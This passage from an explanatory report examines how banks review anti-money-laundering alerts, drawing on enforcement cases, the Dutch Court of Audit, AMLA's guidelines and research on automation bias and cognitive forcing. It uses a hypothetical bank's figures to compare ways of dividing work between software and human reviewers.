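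Coinbase's own quality reviewers found serious problems in March. In May, the company hired an audit firm to examine the work of three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the sampled alerts failed. One contractor failed on 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of a particular type, and another on 73% of a similar sample. Coinbase decided to review again all of the roughly 52,000 alerts that these two had cleared. It did not tell the regulator about the problem until July.

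A failed check probably means that the contractor's work did not justify the decision, whether or not the decision was right, so the failure rates do not measure how many cases the contractors missed. Since most alerts are false, even a contractor who closed every one unread would probably have been right about most of them. NYDFS did find examples of possible money laundering, suspected child sexual abuse material and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase should have caught earlier, as well as SARs that Coinbase filed more than six months after first learning of the activity. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

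Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, let its backlog of alerts grow from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 in 2020, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025). The company had failed to predict how many alerts its growing customer base would generate, and new monitoring tools had added more. Better detection can therefore make review worse if the firm does not hire people to handle the additional alerts.

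Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before an investigation began, and 129 days before the report was filed. Some reports took over a year. The regulator objected that suspicious activity could continue while the alerts waited. It did not find that Block's analysts decided badly, but when a review starts four months late, the money may be gone before even a careful analyst can report it.

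Block also set thresholds that kept some Bitcoin payments from being flagged for review. Using data from one of its suppliers, its system raised no alert unless more than 1% of the recipient wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism, and did not automatically block the payment unless that exposure exceeded 10%. NYDFS objected that Block had no risk analysis to support any threshold above zero. Block paid $40 million in New York, on top of an $80 million settlement with 48 state regulators that CSBS announced in January 2025 in *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*.

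### Alerts closed without a good reason

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises banks' anti-money-laundering work. It is unrelated to the Norwegian bank DNB mentioned earlier. Its recent fines are much smaller than the American ones, but they show more about what happened in individual files.

The supervisor DNB fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million over its monitoring of four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (DNB, 2025) reports that the bank investigated alerts in too little depth, "if at all". The bank also could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics. Both decisions might have been defensible, since a payment that looks odd for one customer can be normal for another, but the bank had no reasons on file.

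Payment Expert's *DNB fines bunq $3 million for AML monitoring failures* (2025) reports that bunq argued in its objection that it uses advanced technology and has since strengthened its systems. The supervisor had already counted the completed repair work in the bank's favour. It rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed in November. Advanced technology is a weak answer to this complaint, because the software had raised the alerts and the bank had not followed them up.

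The clearest case of failed alert review came in 2026, when CCV, a Dutch payment company, was fined €2.65 million. DNB (2026) found that most of the alerts it examined had received inadequate attention. CCV had closed some without sufficient reasons and closed transactions "in bulk" with no further justification. It had forwarded other alerts to a department that did not review them. Anyone looking at the first team's queue would have seen those alerts leave and could easily have assumed that someone had dealt with them.

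For more than two years, CCV's software also did not receive all of the merchants' transactions fully and on time. For 23 months, it had no proper transaction profiles for 4,200 merchants, about 8% of the total. Better reviewers could not have solved this, because analysts can't investigate payments the system never received.

DNB (2026) examined how ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, monitored high-risk customers from September 2023 to September 2024. It found that reviewers questioned customers but relied heavily on their answers without checking them against objective information. The five files it discusses contained large cash withdrawals, frequent commission payments and signs that customers might be evading sanctions on Russia. The bank often closed investigations even when essential information was missing, and it did not consistently consider the warning signs together. The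 bank accepted a fine of €8.5 million, reduced from €10 million because it settled.

The equivalent at Tarn Bank would be an investigator who asks the café owner about the £48,000, hears that it was a refund and closes the case without asking for the agreement. Her file would look more thorough than CCV's bulk closures because it would contain a question, an answer and a decision, but the owner would give the same answer if the money came from fraud.

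### The Dutch audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined the whole Dutch system in a study published in March 2026. Banks' reports of unusual transactions more than doubled, from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to over 530,000 in 2024. The auditors attribute this partly to the central bank's repair programmes, which set deadlines for banks to fix their shortcomings and in practice led to rigorous checks that did not reflect the risk. Until new EU rules apply in 2027, Dutch banks also report at a lower threshold than banks elsewhere in the EU.

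The yearly cost to banks rose from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, much of it for the 13,000 full-time staff. That is about €3,000 per report, although the money also pays for background checks on customers who are never reported.

The Dutch FIU did not assess the quality of the reports it received, and did not know which ones it had dealt with. The central bank did not consider their quality in its supervision either. The auditors assessed it themselves and found that it varied from bank to bank. In the official figures, a Dutch bank that doubled its reports by signing them unread would therefore have looked much like one that had found twice as much suspicious activity.

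The audit also found signs of discrimination. Mosques in particular had to explain the purpose and source of their transactions, even when these involved no cash deposits or foreign transfers, whereas the Catholic and Protestant churches the auditors interviewed did not. Of the reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with a foreign-sounding surname, which is out of proportion to the share of people with a migration background in the Netherlands. The Netherlands Court of Audit could not explain this disparity and says it is not necessarily the result of discrimination. For example, labour migrants may more often be victims of exploitation, and a report can concern a victim's account.

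The surname figure describes the reports that came out of the banks, so it can't show whether the software or the reviewers produced the imbalance. Suppose Tarn Bank sends 500 reports in a month and 309 of them, or 61.8%, concern people with foreign-sounding surnames. Two quite different banks could produce that result:

| | Imbalance arises in the alerts | Imbalance arises in the review |
|---|---|---|
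| Alerts on foreign-sounding surnames | 6,180 | 3,000 |
| Of these, reported | 309 (5%) | 309 (10.3%) |
| Alerts on other surnames | 3,820 | 7,000 |
| Of these, reported | 191 (5%) | 191 (2.7%) |

At the first bank, the analysts treat both groups alike and pass on whatever imbalance the rules created. At the second, they report people with foreign-sounding surnames almost four times as often. Even that difference would not prove prejudice, because the alerts on one group might involve stronger evidence. To find out, a bank would have to compare cases with similar facts.

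The comparison with the general population also has a weakness, because a surname is only a rough guide to a person's background and customers who make similar payments would be a fairer comparison group. The finding is still a good reason for banks to count surnames at each stage, particularly if they plan to train software on past decisions. The answers about mosques are closer to evidence on human review, since they concern the questions banks asked, but they come from interviews with a limited number of institutions.

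### Penalties on individual officers

Most penalties fall on firms, and US penalties grew very large in 2026. American Express was fined $350 million in October over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. The same month, FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion and credited $750 million of that to the OCC, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

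Fining a firm does not reliably change it. *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money laundering recidivism* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the Swiss bank's US brokerage had largely ignored a 2018 order to fix its anti-money-laundering processes. The Dutch central bank had also previously fined both bunq and CCV. This is the best argument for penalising individuals as well, since shareholders pay the firm's fine and the managers who caused the problem may have moved on.

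In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. According to Paul, Weiss, this was the first time FinCEN had penalised a bank compliance officer for such failures. FinCEN cited the bank's alert caps and staff shortage. Its director at the time said that LaFontaine's subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. The fine was less than a thousandth of what the bank and its parent paid. Copeland, in *Individual Accountability in AML Actions*, saw the fine as a further sign that regulators would hold individuals to account.

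Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. In 2014, FinCEN sought a $1 million penalty from him. He argued that the law allowed such penalties only against companies, but in 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

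In the settlement, Haider accepted responsibility for failing to cut off outlets despite strong signs that they were involved in consumer fraud. He had also organised the company so that its fraud department's figures on those outlets generally did not reach the analysts who filed SARs. An analyst could have reviewed every case carefully and still missed the pattern those figures revealed.

Both men had controlled the conditions in which other people made decisions about customers, and neither was penalised for a wrong decision about one customer. To impose civil penalties under the Bank Secrecy Act, the government must show wilfulness, which FinCEN says includes reckless disregard and wilful blindness. An officer who knew she was signing reports unread could in principle be liable under that standard, although neither case tested this.

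Personal liability can also discourage people from writing down what they know. In December 2012, U.S. Bank's new anti-money-laundering officer emailed the chief compliance officer with concerns about unmonitored money transfers. The chief compliance officer dismissed them and rebuked the new officer for putting them in an email. The following year, the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the bank's chief executive.

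### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In one of Elish's examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

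LaFontaine and Haider had more control over the review than almost anyone else at their companies, so they do not fit the description of a crumple zone. The penalties moved responsibility up from the analysts to the executives, which is closer to what critics of the crumple zone would want.

In a December 2009 memo, U.S. Bank's then anti-money-laundering officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and in April 2010 the officer asked to discuss hiring more. The chief compliance officer limited monitoring to what the existing staff could handle. If a regulator had then blamed the junior officer for the missed reports, the officer would have been a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. FinCEN instead treated the shortage as the bank's own violation. In its view, appointing an officer does not satisfy the rules if that person lacks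 the authority, resources or time to do the job.

In the Coinbase case, contractors did the failed reviews, and NYDFS describes three of them as "problematic". But the regulator also criticised the training and supervision that Coinbase had provided, and it penalised the company. Junior staff may take much more blame than published orders show, because a bank that dismisses an analyst over a missed case has no duty to announce it.

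The idea applies most naturally to an officer like the one at Tarn Bank. She can be personally liable for failing to report, although she did not choose the software, its cut-off or the number of analysts. She is most exposed when the software recommends closing a case and she has too little time to find the evidence against doing so. Her signature then lets the bank tell its supervisor that a person made the decision.

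### Rules, staffing and learned models

None of the regulators in the alert-review cases above blamed a model trained on past data for recommending the wrong outcome, or found that an officer had signed a report drafted by a language model without reading it. U.S. Bank missed reports mainly because of fixed queries, caps and a shortage of investigators. Its software also used "profiling", but FinCEN objected to the bank's cap on the results, not the profiles. Coinbase and Block had too few people to handle their alerts, and Block had thresholds it could not justify. CCV had missing data and closed alerts in bulk. At ABN AMRO, the fault was in how people investigated. The fine on bunq also concerned follow-up of alerts, regardless of the technology that produced them.

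These cases are therefore only indirect evidence about AI. They show that firms under pressure will limit what reviewers see, hurry them or accept decisions without reasons, and software that recommends closing alerts would make all three easier. U.S. Bank needed a visible cap to limit alerts to the number its staff could review. A bank with a scoring model could do the same by raising the score an alert needs to reach a person, and could describe the change as an improvement in accuracy.

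The absence of AI cases may also reflect slow enforcement. ABN AMRO's conduct, the most recent in these Dutch and New York cases, dates from September 2024, and the fine followed almost two years later. The gap was three years for bunq and more than three and a half for U.S. Bank's alert caps. At that pace, penalties over the systems banks are installing in late 2026 will probably not appear before 2028.

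## Deciding which alerts need a person

Banks can't wait for those penalties before deciding which alerts a person will read. The decision determines how many analysts a bank needs and which of the software's mistakes they might catch.

### Ways to divide the work

Traditionally, the software recommends an outcome for every alert and an analyst makes the decision. If closing an alert takes five minutes and escalating one takes 20, Tarn Bank's analysts would need about 1,180 hours a month. They would spend 717 of those hours, the work of about five full-time people, on the 8,600 alerts that the software recommends closing.

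Under automatic closure, the software closes every alert below a chosen score without anyone reading it. A bank can also have a person review a random sample of the closed alerts. A later section explains how the bank uses this sample to estimate how many cases it missed. Sampling also makes it riskier for criminals to repeat payments they have learned will score low, because a person may review the resulting alerts.

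Routing by uncertainty sends people the alerts whose classification is least certain. Tarn Bank's analysts would get those with scores near the cut-off, while high-scoring alerts would go straight to an investigator and low-scoring ones would close automatically. But a laundering scheme that never appeared in the training data may get a very low score, and the alert would then close without human review.

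Routing by consequence depends on how bad a mistake would be. An alert about possible terrorist financing would go to a person whatever its score, and so would one that could lead to a customer losing their account. But it is seldom clear from the payments what is at stake. The café's £48,000 would look the same whether it came from tax evasion or human trafficking.

### The 8,600 closures at Tarn Bank

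If Tarn Bank closes the 8,600 alerts automatically, it saves 717 hours a month but misses the 50 real cases among those alerts. The loss depends on how many of the 50 its analysts would have found. If they accept every recommendation, the bank loses nothing, because they would have closed all 50 themselves. If they would have found half, the bank loses 25 cases and saves about 29 hours for each.

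The bank could also lower the cut-off and use some of those hours to review the additional escalations. As calculated earlier, the software would then catch 25 more real cases and recommend 2,375 escalations instead of 1,400. The table is based on 20 minutes for each alert that is recommended for escalation or included in a sample, and five minutes for each of the other closures.

| Method | Analysts' hours a month | Real cases closed |
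|---|---|---|
| Review everything, accept every closure | 1,183 | 50 |
| Review everything, find half of the wrong closures | about 1,190 | 25 |
| Close 8,600 automatically | 467 | 50 |
| Close 8,600 automatically, sample 500 of them | 633 | about 47 |
| Lower the cut-off, close the other 7,625 automatically | 792 | 25 |

Analysts using the lower cut-off do as well as a fairly attentive team that reads every alert, in about two-thirds of the time. That result depends on the invented error rates and on analysts recognising the extra 25 cases when they see them. Investigators might also receive more weak cases. Still, a bank that wants to find more laundering should compare automatic closure with other uses of the same hours, not only with the present arrangement.

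Automatic closure also changes which cases the bank misses. A tired analyst may close a launderer's alert in March and escalate a similar one in April, but software that gives a pattern a low score will keep doing so until somebody changes the model. The 50 missed cases could therefore involve many of the same customers each time.

### Learning to defer

None of these methods accounts for the analyst's skill. An alert that the software can't classify confidently may also be hard for the analyst, and passing it on would then take up her time for little benefit. Learning to defer is a way of training software to pass on the cases that a person would handle better.

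For an alert *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the expected cost of mistakes if the software decides, *h*(*x*) the expected cost of mistakes if the analyst decides, and *c* the cost of her time. The alert should go to her when

*h*(*x*) + *c* < *m*(*x*).

For a whole queue, let *r*(*x*) be 1 if an alert goes to the analyst and 0 if the software keeps it. The aim is to choose the values of *r* that minimise

Σ [ *r*(*x*) × (*h*(*x*) + *c*) + (1 − *r*(*x*)) × *m*(*x*) ],

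while sending her no more than *K* alerts, the number she has time for. If too many alerts qualify, she gets those where her judgement saves the most.

Suppose that missing a real case is as bad as 19 unnecessary escalations. The analyst misses 20% of real cases and escalates 5% of harmless ones, and her time costs 0.3 of an unnecessary escalation per alert. Three alerts would then go as follows:

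| Chance that the alert merits a report | Software's better choice | Cost if the software decides | Cost if the analyst decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Close | 0.38 | 0.43 | Software |
| 10% | Escalate | 0.90 | 0.73 | Analyst |
| 60% | Escalate | 0.40 | 2.60 | Software |

The analyst gets the middle alert, much as she would under routing by uncertainty. The two methods give different results when her skill varies. If she habitually accepts payments from building firms, *h*(*x*) is high for the café's alert, and the system should send it to a colleague or handle it automatically. If she copies the software, *h*(*x*) equals *m*(*x*), so her review is never worth the cost of her time.

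### Results on simulated fraud analysts

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) tested these ideas on bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. The applications came from a public dataset of a million artificial records modelled on a real bank's. The researchers, several of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, also simulated 50 analysts whose errors depended on the details of each application. Some relied heavily on the software's score, some considered few facts, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

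In the simplest method, the software declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. In a more ambitious version, a second model predicted each analyst's chance of a mistake on each application. The system then assigned the applications to minimise the total predicted cost, within each analyst's daily limit.

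The researchers scored every method by a loss that counted one missed fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly declined applications. The software alone had a loss of 918.

| Simulated team | Applications assigned at random | Applications matched to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Considers few facts | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Leans heavily on the score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
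| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Every team in the table reduced the loss by at least 11%. Under random assignment, the team that relied on the software's score reduced it the least, as expected from the formula. But matching applications to analysts made results worse for the mixed and standard teams. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds, caught or missed, for the second model to predict analysts' mistakes well. Matching worked better for teams whose behaviour was easier to predict.

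The biased team had the lowest loss of all. Yet under random assignment, one age group's rate of wrongful rejection was four to five times the other's with this team, compared with three times for the software alone. The loss counts mistakes regardless of who suffers from them, so a bank that minimised it could end up preferring its most prejudiced analysts.

Later work is closer to how banks handle alerts. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), one model first decides which applications to flag, and the system assigns only the flagged ones. Even perfect assignment therefore can't recover a fraud that the first model missed. The paper tests two settings, in which the first model flags either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications.

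This method is harder to apply to money laundering because Tarn Bank's records count every closure as correct, so its analysts appear never to miss a case. A system trained on those records would set *h*(*x*) far too low and send analysts alerts they handle badly. To estimate the analysts' real error rate, the bank would need to review some of their decisions a second time, more carefully. The results in the table come from simulated analysts, and the researchers knew the right answer to every alert. The results therefore show what the method can do with information that no bank has.

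### The EU authority's guidelines

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA (2026), published draft guidelines on monitoring on 3 June and took comments until 3 September. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), the draft allows automatic closure, but banks should use it only for cases in which automated analysis has found no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material sign of risk.

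The condition can be strict or very loose, depending on how a bank reads "unusual". The café's alert was triggered because a credit was more than three times the account's usual monthly income. On a strict reading, that is unusual by definition, and the software could close the alert only if further analysis explained the payment, for instance by matching it to an earlier invoice. On a loose reading, the software could close any alert with a low score. Tarn Bank could then close all 8,600 alerts and comply, even though 50 of them merited a report, because the condition concerns what the analysis finds and the analysis found nothing in those 50.

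Supervisors would have some ways to resist the loose reading. Under the draft, banks must regularly test their monitoring, be able to explain their tools to the authorities, and validate any material change in method. Owning advanced technology is not by itself evidence that monitoring works. The draft also expects human oversight of advanced tools, but A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships* summarises this as effective oversight "where appropriate", so the bank would first judge where a person is needed. However, Article 76(5) of the regulation itself requires meaningful human intervention in some decisions on the customer's account.

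AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026, as *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reported the same day. The condition on automatic closure described above comes from the draft, so a bank should check it against the final wording before relying on it. Two of the final paragraphs quoted in the article are relevant to closure. When a bank has to verify information, the customer's word alone is not sufficient, so software should not close the café's alert merely because the owner wrote back that the money was a refund. Monitoring should also be able to detect networks that may conceal who controls an activity or what it is for, which would be hard to do with a score calculated without any information about the other party to a payment.

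### The payment industry's response

The Electronic Money Association, a trade body whose members include PayPal, Revolut and Coinbase, did not comment on automatic closure in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026). Its main concern about technology was that firms might have to buy it. It wanted AMLA to distinguish a duty to consider AI from a duty to use it, since fixed rules or manual checks may work well for a small firm. It also wanted supervisors to judge monitoring by how well it works, whatever the technology.

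The Electronic Money Association also asked how much a firm must know about a tool it buys. The draft calls for the firm to have enough information to oversee, explain and challenge the tool. The association thinks a firm should be able to meet that standard without seeing the source code, the training data or the model's internal settings, as long as it understands the tool's assumptions and limitations.

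This is mostly reasonable. An analyst doesn't need source code to disagree with a score, and a bank can measure wrong closures by having people examine closed alerts. But the seller has to disclose what the model leaves out, such as documents or the age of the paying company, and announce any changes to the model. If the seller updates it without notice in June, the bank's test results from May may no longer apply to the software closing its alerts.

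The association also objected to the draft's frequent use of "materially", which national supervisors could interpret differently. The closure condition has the same weakness, since it depends on whether a sign of risk is "material". The association asked AMLA to delete a passage requiring monitoring to identify possible sanctions evasion, but the final text still includes such a requirement.

### Green's case against human oversight

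These arguments assume that a person can supervise the software. The American scholar Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. Because the policies assume they can, he says, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools without dealing with the flaws.

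The experiments on automation bias described earlier give Green's first claim considerable support, although some experienced reviewers resisted wrong advice. A bank's investigator can also gather evidence that the software never had, by looking up the building-supplies company and asking the café owner for the refund agreement. The claim therefore applies most strongly to an analyst who has five minutes and sees only what the software displays.

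The claim about legitimacy has a parallel in data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, which gives a company a reason to add a person and keep the same software. The regulators' guidelines against token involvement help only if somebody checks what that person does, and a bank's customer cannot check because the reports are secret.

Green proposes that a government agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the person and keep the algorithm. Banks are private, but they monitor customers because the state requires it, so the burden of proof could reasonably apply to them too. Tarn Bank would have to show that its analysts catch a useful share of wrong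 closures before it counted their review as a safeguard. Public approval would be harder to arrange, because publishing how the software works would help launderers avoid it.

### Privacy First's proposed ban

Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, asked AMLA to prohibit banks and public authorities from using automated risk profiling to fight crime. Its response to the draft cites a report by Amnesty International and advice from the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, and argues that such systems discriminate and have not proved effective. It also objects that the draft does not require human intervention to be meaningful. In its view, human intervention could not be a real safeguard anyway, because a human being is "simply incapable of assessing the outputs of automated systems" that judge whether someone is a criminal.

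Parts of this argument have good support. The Netherlands Court of Audit found signs of discrimination in banks' checks, and the Dutch authorities could not say what their system of reports achieved. However, Privacy First also describes automated profiling as already prohibited, which is hard to reconcile with Article 76(5), which expressly allows banks to make automated decisions. The State Commission addressed its advice to the government, and Privacy First extends it to banks on the ground that they perform a public task.

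A ban would also not remove the prejudice of the people who took over. The mosques in the Dutch audit complained about the questions banks asked them, and staff can ask unfair questions without software. Privacy First wants banks to monitor low-risk customers much less and concentrate on high-risk groups. Somebody would have to define those groups, and a careless definition could single out the same mosques.

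Staff could not read enough payments to replace the software. Redhead estimates that alerts staff raise lead to reports far more often than software alerts do, but employees notice only the customers they deal with. If the software were banned, Tarn Bank would probably file fewer weak reports but miss much more laundering.

The foundation's fallback proposal is more persuasive. If automated systems ever became acceptable, the foundation would want an independent body, such as an ombudsman, that could receive complaints, see confidential information and intervene. The café owner can't challenge a report whose existence is secret, but an ombudsman could read it without revealing it. A country could adopt this safeguard without banning automated systems.

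### Whether people add anything to weak alerts

The business case for automation is that having people review weak alerts adds cost without improving accuracy. The simulation by Alves and colleagues offers some support for this. When they raised the share of applications the mixed team could review from 20% to 50%, the loss under random assignment changed by less than 2%, sometimes for the worse. The extra applications had lower scores, and analysts who reviewed them caught some frauds but also rejected honest applicants. These analysts were simulated, so the result may partly reflect the error rates the researchers gave them.

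At Tarn Bank, too, paying people to accept 8,600 recommendations achieves nothing. But the argument holds only if the alerts are weak, and a low score does not prove that they are. U.S. Bank discovered how much suspicious activity lay below its alert limits only because its staff had tested some of the transactions there.

People who examine closed alerts also provide the only new evidence about them. Without that evidence, the next model is trained on the software's own mistakes. Examining a few hundred alerts carefully is more useful than glancing at all of them, so there is a good case for reviewing a sample rather than all or none.

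### Who answers for the report

Supporters of requiring the officer's signature argue that a person must be accountable for a report that can start a criminal investigation. Unlike software, an officer can explain the decision in court and can lose their job over it. In the HSBC case, the bank had to prove that a person had actually suspected the customer, and it could do so because that person had made the decision himself.

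One reply is that the bank can be held accountable for its reports without a signature on each one, as it is for its other automated systems. Regulators fined U.S. Bank, and later one of its executives, over automated limits on alerts. A signature may even weaken accountability if it directs blame towards an officer with little control over the software, a problem Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

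For reports, the case for a human decision still seems stronger. The customer cannot correct a mistake, and the FIU sees only what the bank sends, so the officer may be the last person able to notice that the draft left out the refund. That is a reason for her to read the file, and her signature adds little if she hasn't. The requirement is also manageable, since Tarn Bank has only about 500 reports a month to decide, compared with 8,600 closures. If 24 decisions a day are too many for one officer, the bank can appoint a deputy with the same authority.

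Closures need a different kind of accountability because nobody can meaningfully sign 8,600 of them. They all follow from the choice of a cut-off score, so a named manager can sign that choice instead, with the estimated number of missed cases written beside it, and decide again whenever the software or the estimate changes.

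## Setting up the review so that the officer reaches a judgement

A manager who signs for the cut-off takes responsibility for the alerts that nobody reads. The officer is still responsible for the cases that reach her, but she can sign them without reading them. The bank can make that less likely by choosing the order in which she sees information, what she has to write down and how much time she gets.

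### One case in five steps

One of Tarn Bank's customers imports ceramic tiles. The firm has two directors and has banked there for six years. It usually pays three or four foreign suppliers a month in uneven amounts, such as £7,312.40, and has never sent more than £15,000 at once. In March it sends five transfers of exactly £20,000 to a foreign company it has never paid before.

When the officer opens the case, her screen does not show the software's recommendation to escalate, the investigator's agreement, or the report that a language model has drafted.

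1. **Raw evidence.** She reads the account history, the customer's file and the documents the investigator collected. These include a pro forma invoice (a bill that a seller sends before delivery) for £60,000 of tiles, payable in three equal instalments. The first three transfers match it. Nothing matches the last two, and the day before each of them £20,000 arrived from a man with no known link to the firm.
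2. **Provisional view.** She writes that the first three transfers look like a purchase and that she suspects the last two. She puts her confidence at 70% and notes that an order for the other £40,000 would change her mind. The system saves this entry, and she can't edit it later.
3. **Recommendation and draft.** The screen now shows "escalate", with round sums, a new payee and a break with past behaviour as the reasons. The draft calls all five transfers unexplained and leaves out the invoice.
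4. **Two explanations.** The best innocent explanation is that the man lent the firm money for a second order and the paperwork is late. The best suspicious one is that he is sending his own money abroad through a genuine importer, whose real order makes the other payments look normal. She looks for a fact that fits only one of them. When the investigator asked about the second £40,000, the director said "more stock" and didn't mention a lender, which fits the suspicious explanation better.
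5. **Decision.** She reports the last two transfers, describes the invoice that covers the other three, and deletes the sentence that called them unexplained.

The officer agreed with the software that the case merited a report, so her override rate would not reflect her review. But without her correction, the report to the FIU would have given the unexplained amount as £100,000, when the true figure was £40,000.

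| Step | Minutes | What it is meant to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the raw evidence | 5 | Relying on a summary that omits the invoice | More time than any other step |
| Write a provisional view | 1 | Anchoring on the draft | She may defend a wrong first view |
| See the recommendation and draft | 2 | Missing something the software noticed | Wrong advice may sway her |
| Write both explanations | 2 | Reading every fact as support for one story | Effort, and stock phrases once she tires |
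| Decide and correct the report | 2 | Signing a text that differs from her view | Correcting takes longer than signing |

The minutes are assumptions. The evidence for the steps is uneven, and most of it comes from people who were not compliance officers.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The second step is a form of cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people must think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs are used for the same purpose.

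Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested a replacement. Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. When the AI was wrong, the results for picking out the ingredient were:

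| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did far better. Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%). The three kinds of forcing step worked about equally well. Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a bank that chose its screens by staff preference could easily pick a less effective one.

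An experiment by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, is closer to what the officer does. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about the third. On that case, 66% of those who made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who had judged first then saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change their own. Their accuracy fell to 43%, compared with 34% for the other group at the same step, and this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

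The advice therefore undid most of the benefit of judging first. Of the 150 people, 67 retreated to a "medium" probability of guilt, and only 25 accepted the wrong verdict. The bank equivalent would be an officer who saw that the invoice explained three of the five transfers, read the confident draft, and signed a vague report on all five. This is why the provisional view is locked. If she wants to depart from it, the screen can prompt her to say which fact changed her mind.

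Hiding the advice altogether would deprive officers of help when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its view judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's suggestions. The suggestions led them to correct between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, depending on the doctor, although the doctors also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis.

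Other recent trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca's results hint at the same difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among workers who enjoyed effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance.

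*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested exercises that resemble the fourth step. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group the most, but no group differed significantly from the one that did neither. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one. In a model that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group that did neither exercise.

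The case for the two explanations therefore rests more on argument than on trials. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most forcing designs still explain only the machine's choice and don't help people weigh the alternatives. It proposes support organised around competing hypotheses. This suits money-laundering reviews, where the same five transfers can fit two explanations and the officer needs the fact that separates them. But if Tarn Bank had to drop one of the five steps to save time, it should probably drop this one.

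The provisional view has somewhat better support and takes a minute to record. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar step for accountants, who would record a conclusion, the key evidence and a confidence from 0 to 100% before seeing any output from a language model. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or merely strengthens a wrong first impression.

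### What explanations do

On average, explanations seem to make people agree with software more. A list of reasons may therefore not help a reviewer notice when the software is wrong, though banks often hope it will. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

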